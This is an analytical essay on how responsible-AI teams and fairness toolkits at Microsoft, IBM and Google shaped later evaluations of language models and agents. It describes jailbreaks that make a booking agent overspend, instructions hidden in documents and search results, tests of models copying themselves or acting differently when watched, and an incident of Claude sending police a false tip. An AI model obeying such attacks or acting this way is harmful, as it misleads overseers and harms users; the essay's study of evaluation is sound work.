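People can stay in a company or field while the purpose of their work changes. Nushi has left Microsoft and lists Nvidia as her employer on social media, where she posts about software for evaluating language models (Nushi, 2025). Ece Kamar, who worked with Nushi on the original error-analysis research, now runs a lab called AI Frontiers. Microsoft Research describes the lab's work as extending AI models' capabilities, efficiency and control. The lab also worked with the red team on *Just Do It!?*, the study of agents that pursue goals blindly.

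Minsoo Thigpen's career is less prominent but may be better evidence of priorities, because product managers help decide what ships. Thigpen announced Microsoft's first safety evaluations for generated text in 2024 and its automated red teaming in 2025. The Microsoft blog account that posted the 2024 announcement had also announced the general release of the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure in November 2022.

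Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* also credits Thigpen and Sameki, under product management. Under science, it credits Wallach, Chouldechova, Magooda (first author of the 2023 framework) and six other people whom Microsoft Research lists as members of Wallach's center. It separately thanks Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the AI Red Team, among others. ASSERT therefore came mainly from people who work on measurement and fairness, with some help from security.

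### IBM and Google

After AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, IBM reused the "360" name for ICX360, which explains a language model's output, and AI Steerability 360, which adjusts a model's behaviour. IBM also kept some of the same people, including Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, who co-wrote both the 2018 paper on fairness and the 2026 paper on steering.

The two toolkits also have a similar structure. AI Fairness 360 sorts its bias fixes by the modelling stage they change, and lets developers chain them. IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* describes four places to intervene: the prompt, the weights, the model's internal states and the choice of each word. Developers can combine these methods, and IBM compares the result to a classical machine-learning pipeline. Given the shared author, the similarity is fairly good evidence that the steering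 toolkit took its structure from the fairness toolkit, though many engineers would sort methods by stage without having seen the earlier work.

IBM presents AI Steerability 360 and ICX360 as a set with a third product, AI Risk Atlas Nexus, which catalogues existing and emerging AI risks. Users of the atlas start with the harms instead of having to work out which harm each metric represents, as users of AI Fairness 360 did in 2018.

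Most of IBM's examples of harm are still about text. One steering method can make a model decline prompts that contain hate speech or adult content, and another steers it away from toxic language word by word. An IBM Research training session on the two newer 360 toolkits uses reducing toxic output as its running example. None of these examples involves an agent with tools.

Google's developers turned to language models earlier. Wexler and Pushkarna, who had worked on the What-If Tool, also helped develop the Language Interpretability Tool, which Google released in 2020. It lets a user edit a sentence and rerun the model, much as the What-If Tool did with a row of data. The two developers also worked on LLM Comparator (2024), which helps people read two models' answers side by side and see which kinds of prompts one model handles better. Like the What-If Tool, these tools let users inspect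 single cases and subsets, but users are still inspecting a model's answers rather than an agent's actions.

### Three teams that closed

Between November 2022 and November 2023, three large companies closed or split up teams that worked on responsible AI.

Twitter was the first to cut its team, ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, which Rumman Chowdhury led. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* reports that the company let the entire team go during the mass layoffs of November 2022. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs.

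Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that the company eliminated the rest in March 2023. Most of the original members moved elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told them that leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed".

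Meta then disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that most of the team's members would move to the generative AI group. The others went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*, and a spokesperson said the changes would help the company "better scale" its work on safety.

Microsoft and Meta kept much of the expertise but no longer had a separate team for it. That matters because a product group and an independent team have different reasons to raise a problem. In 2022, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly and threaten their income. The team proposed blocking prompts that included living artists' names and creating a marketplace for the artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither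 before the test launch, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

Microsoft later added an automated evaluator for copyrighted material. It could detect a copied passage, but no defect rate would include the commissions an artist loses to imitations. In the team's other product, a role-playing game called Judgment Call, designers imagined harms before they built anything. Work like this is harder to package as a software library than a metric, so it may be more likely to be lost when its team disbands.

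Twitter's closure of Chowdhury's team shows that people can also take an idea with them when they leave a company. In 2021 the team ran a contest that offered outsiders $7,000 in prizes for finding harms in Twitter's image-cropping algorithm. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) explains that the contest followed software companies' existing practice of paying people who reported security flaws. Fairness work borrowed from security in this case, though one might expect the reverse.

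Chowdhury then co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which helped organize a public test of language models at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DEF CON's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* mentions the Twitter contest in Chowdhury's biography. InfoconDB's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* reproduces the organizers' reading list, which includes both papers on bias bounties and a competition in evading security models. The event therefore had documented precedents in both fields, although the team behind the Twitter contest no longer existed.

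### What became of the software

Microsoft's people carried over into agent safety better than their Responsible AI dashboard did. After the company's 2024 developer conference, a customer asked on a forum why the dashboard wasn't available in the product for OpenAI models. A Microsoft employee replied that it was useful for "traditional ML models" but that language models had turned out to need different techniques.

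Microsoft's *Tools and practices* still lists the older tools (Fairlearn, InterpretML, Error Analysis and the dashboard) alongside PyRIT. This is weak evidence that they are maintained, because a company can leave a link up for years after the last release. The evidence is strongest for Fairlearn, an independent project with named maintainers. Half of them worked for Microsoft in August 2023, when Lutz wrote that the project now put its educational materials ahead of its Python code. To find out whether Error Analysis and the dashboard are maintained, someone would need to check for recent releases and replies to bug reports.

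### The argument from continuity

The claim that all this shaped Microsoft's priorities has four steps:

1. The people who built the toolkits stayed and went on to test generative systems.
2. They brought their categories of harm with them, along with a preference for tools that developers run themselves.
3. Those habits, more than outside pressure, determined what Microsoft measured first.
4. So Microsoft measured harmful text before it measured harmful actions.

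The last step is easy to check because Microsoft announced its evaluators publicly. An evaluator is a ready-made test that scores an AI system's output for one kind of problem.

| Date | New evaluators or tools |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Quality of generated text |
| March 2024 | Hateful and unfair, sexual, violent and self-harm-related content; jailbreaks |
| By January 2025 | Hidden instructions in documents; protected material |
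| April 2025 | Insecure code and unfounded claims about a person, as safety; tool calls and task adherence, as quality |
| November 2025 | Prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data and task adherence, as agent risks |
| June 2026 | ASSERT, which tests an agent against the developer's own policy |

Harmful text did come first, by about 20 months. In April 2025 Microsoft announced task adherence, or how well an agent follows its instructions, as a measure of quality. That November it included task adherence among the risks that its red-teaming service tests for.

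But a matching order doesn't show what caused it. Each of the earlier steps needs its own evidence.

The people and teams who worked on tabular models mostly went on to work on agents, including Bird's team, Wallach's center and several of the product managers. Nushi, who left, and the Ethics and Society team, which was disbanded, are exceptions.

The second step is only half right. Fairlearn compares results between groups, while each of the four content evaluators of March 2024 gives a severity score to one reply at a time. The "hateful and unfair" category is the closest to the older work, at least in name, and the other three look more like the categories a social network uses to moderate posts. If the fairness researchers had simply reused their old categories, there would probably be a test of whether the chatbot answers some groups of users less accurately than others.

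The preference for developer tools carried over much more clearly. Nushi told Microsoft that data scientists could build the tabular toolkits' functions themselves, but that doing so for every project would take too much time. *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) describes much the same convenience for generated text. In a workflow that would have been mostly familiar to a lender's data scientist, a developer picks metrics from a menu, sets a threshold, compares versions and opens the failed cases one by one.

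### How content harms got into the security tests

Microsoft's first jailbreak measure shows an effect of the content categories that is easy to miss in a list of dates. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The developer runs each test prompt twice, once as written and once with a known jailbreak added. A judge scores both replies for the four content harms, and Microsoft then calculates

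$$\text{jailbreak defect rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the jailbreak raised the severity score}}{\text{all cases}}$$

This works for a chatbot whose worst failure is writing something vile. But suppose a jailbreak gets the booking agent to spend €2,000 on a hotel room and send a polite confirmation. The reply contains no hate, sexual content, violence or mention of self-harm, so it gets the lowest severity both times and the attack is counted as failed.

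The measure can also overstate a jailbreak's effect. If 8% of replies would get a higher score on a second try just because the model and judge vary, a useless jailbreak will have a defect rate of 8%. Running the unaltered prompts twice would reveal this.

Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (April 2025) describes the next version, which combined the security team's PyRIT with the existing evaluators. PyRIT supplied the attacks, but the evaluators were used to score whether they had succeeded, so the automatic scans covered only content harms. In Microsoft's sample code from November 2025, the four content harms are the "base criteria" and the three agent tests are an addition that a developer can switch off.

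This is the best evidence for the continuity argument, because it shows that an existing set of categories limited what a new tool could detect. But it supports a narrower claim than the original one, because the categories that carried over were the ones Microsoft chose for chatbots in 2024, and most of those didn't come from the tabular toolkits.

### Other explanations

Customer demand alone could have produced the same order of evaluators, without continuity. Microsoft says customers asked its Azure team for explanations and fairness checks before they asked for the dashboard. It gives a similar reason for the agent tools. *One requirement, many failure paths* begins with a question that customers building agents keep asking. In early 2024 most of these customers were probably building chatbots, so they needed tests of text. When Microsoft introduced its red-teaming service in 2025, a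 director at Accenture said the firm was creating more agent applications than ever.

I would give this explanation real weight if it didn't come from the seller.

A company can describe almost any product as a response to customers. Microsoft hasn't published its customers' requests, so outsiders can't check which came first or which it turned down.

Public incidents may also have shaped priorities. In 2016, two years before work on Fairlearn began, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to post hateful messages. That experience might have led the company to test for hateful text first, whoever was on the team. The timing fits less well for incidents involving agents. Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, eight months after Microsoft announced its tests for prohibited actions, so the incident can't have prompted them.

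The role of security teams better explains the later part of the timeline. In April 2025, when Microsoft's product evaluators still treated an agent's tool calls as a matter of quality, its AI Red Team published the taxonomy of 27 ways that agents fail. The two groups had different priorities even though they were at the same company and were looking at similar products. This is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that a team's background matters. The comparison is rough, though, because publishing a list of failures takes much less work than shipping a reliable test for them.

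The security team has since moved into developer tools too. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT but is for the engineers who write an agent. They can run its attacks as ordinary software tests. RAMPART appeared in May 2026, about two weeks before ASSERT. The preference for tools that developers run themselves is therefore not limited to people from the fairness toolkits.

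Regulation also had some influence. Microsoft's November 2025 announcement gives social scoring as an example of an action that an agent must never take, and ASSERT's developers used it as one of five behaviours in a validation study. Few businesses would consider social scoring a likely fault in a customer-service agent, but the European Union's AI Act has banned it since February 2025, which is probably why it was included.

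Official guidance may also explain some of the similarity between companies. IBM says its three newer products help developers "map, measure, and manage" risks, and Microsoft groups its tools under the same three verbs. These are three of the four functions in the risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. Companies that follow the same framework can end up with similar products without sharing any staff.

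These explanations are compatible. Continuity best explains the form of Microsoft's tools and the measurement theory behind them. Demand for chatbots is enough to explain why text came first, and the security team probably did the most to add agents' actions to the list. The third step of the argument, that habits mattered more than outside pressure, has the least support.

### What the same people built for agents

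ASSERT is a useful test of the argument because its developers were free to choose a method for agents. The method they chose starts with a definition. A developer describes a requirement in plain language, and ASSERT turns it into an explicit list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit before any test runs. This is the step from background concept to systematized concept that Wallach and colleagues recommend.

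The method comes from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, by Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, including Wallach and Chouldechova. In one version, a language model writes the definition directly. In another, software agents gather the literature and then play a panel of experts who discuss what to look for. Agarwal and colleagues tried both versions on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. These are properties of text, so even the research behind an agent tool started with content.

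Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) calls the approach "specifically validated for safety evaluation". ASSERT's own validation study is better evidence for agents, since two of the five behaviours it examined were task adherence and tool use. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a simpler in-house method, a modest gain that Microsoft measured itself.

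A demonstration with a banking agent shows what carried over from the toolkits. The policy required verified authorization before the agent read or changed any sensitive customer's data. The agent had a working check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records never called it. ASSERT found the gap by varying the type of record, much as Error Analysis might find a cohort of applicants for whom a model makes many errors. A rule that covered every service cut violations from 8% to 0%, while a stricter prompt only cut them to 6%. With 72 test prompts, the difference between 8% and 6% could easily be due to chance. The drop to 0% is more convincing because the rule blocks the action whatever the model writes.

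The second test used customers who claimed an authority they couldn't prove. Here Microsoft reported two kinds of error, as a lender does when it counts both bad loans and good applicants turned away:

| Set-up | Forbidden behaviour | Legitimate requests mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Sterner prompt | 0% | 47% |
| Separate classifier | 0% | 27% |

The original agent also mishandled 27% of legitimate requests. Unlike the sterner prompt, the classifier therefore added safety without a measured increase in these errors. A bank might still hesitate to release an agent with that error rate. Microsoft notes that all of these cases are synthetic and don't measure how often such failures happen in use.

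### Evaluators who started somewhere else

Some organizations tested autonomous action from the start. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave that team early access to GPT-4. By March 2023, a year before Microsoft's first content evaluators, the team had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. So the lack of capable agents can't be the whole reason Microsoft started with text.

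The comparison favours the continuity argument, since METR came from alignment research and looked first for the dangers that alignment research had predicted. But METR was also looking for catastrophic risks in a single new model, while Microsoft was selling routine tests to thousands of businesses. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests hacking and other dangerous abilities, also differ from Microsoft in both origin and task. Comparing these groups with Microsoft therefore can't separate the effects of the two differences.

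A company that relies on its own staff will mostly find the failures that its staff know how to look for. Outsiders with other priorities can correct these blind spots only if they see enough of the company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access in October and November 2026.

People often describe this split as one between AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics-side critics argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Safety-side critics reply that a field focused on present harms will be unprepared for systems people can't control. Joint work at Microsoft has crossed some boundaries, but mostly the one between fairness and security. Neither Lutz nor Bird lists a position at an alignment organization.

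The split leaves gaps in testing on both sides. A test of whether an agent can copy itself won't show that a calendar agent gives staff outside the US worse hours, and an evaluator for hateful text won't detect a forbidden payment. ASSERT's example combines several concerns in one travel-planning agent, which must not invent fares, exceed the budget, stereotype a traveller by age or disability, or obey instructions hidden in search results. Microsoft's description of that example doesn't mention checking whether the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.
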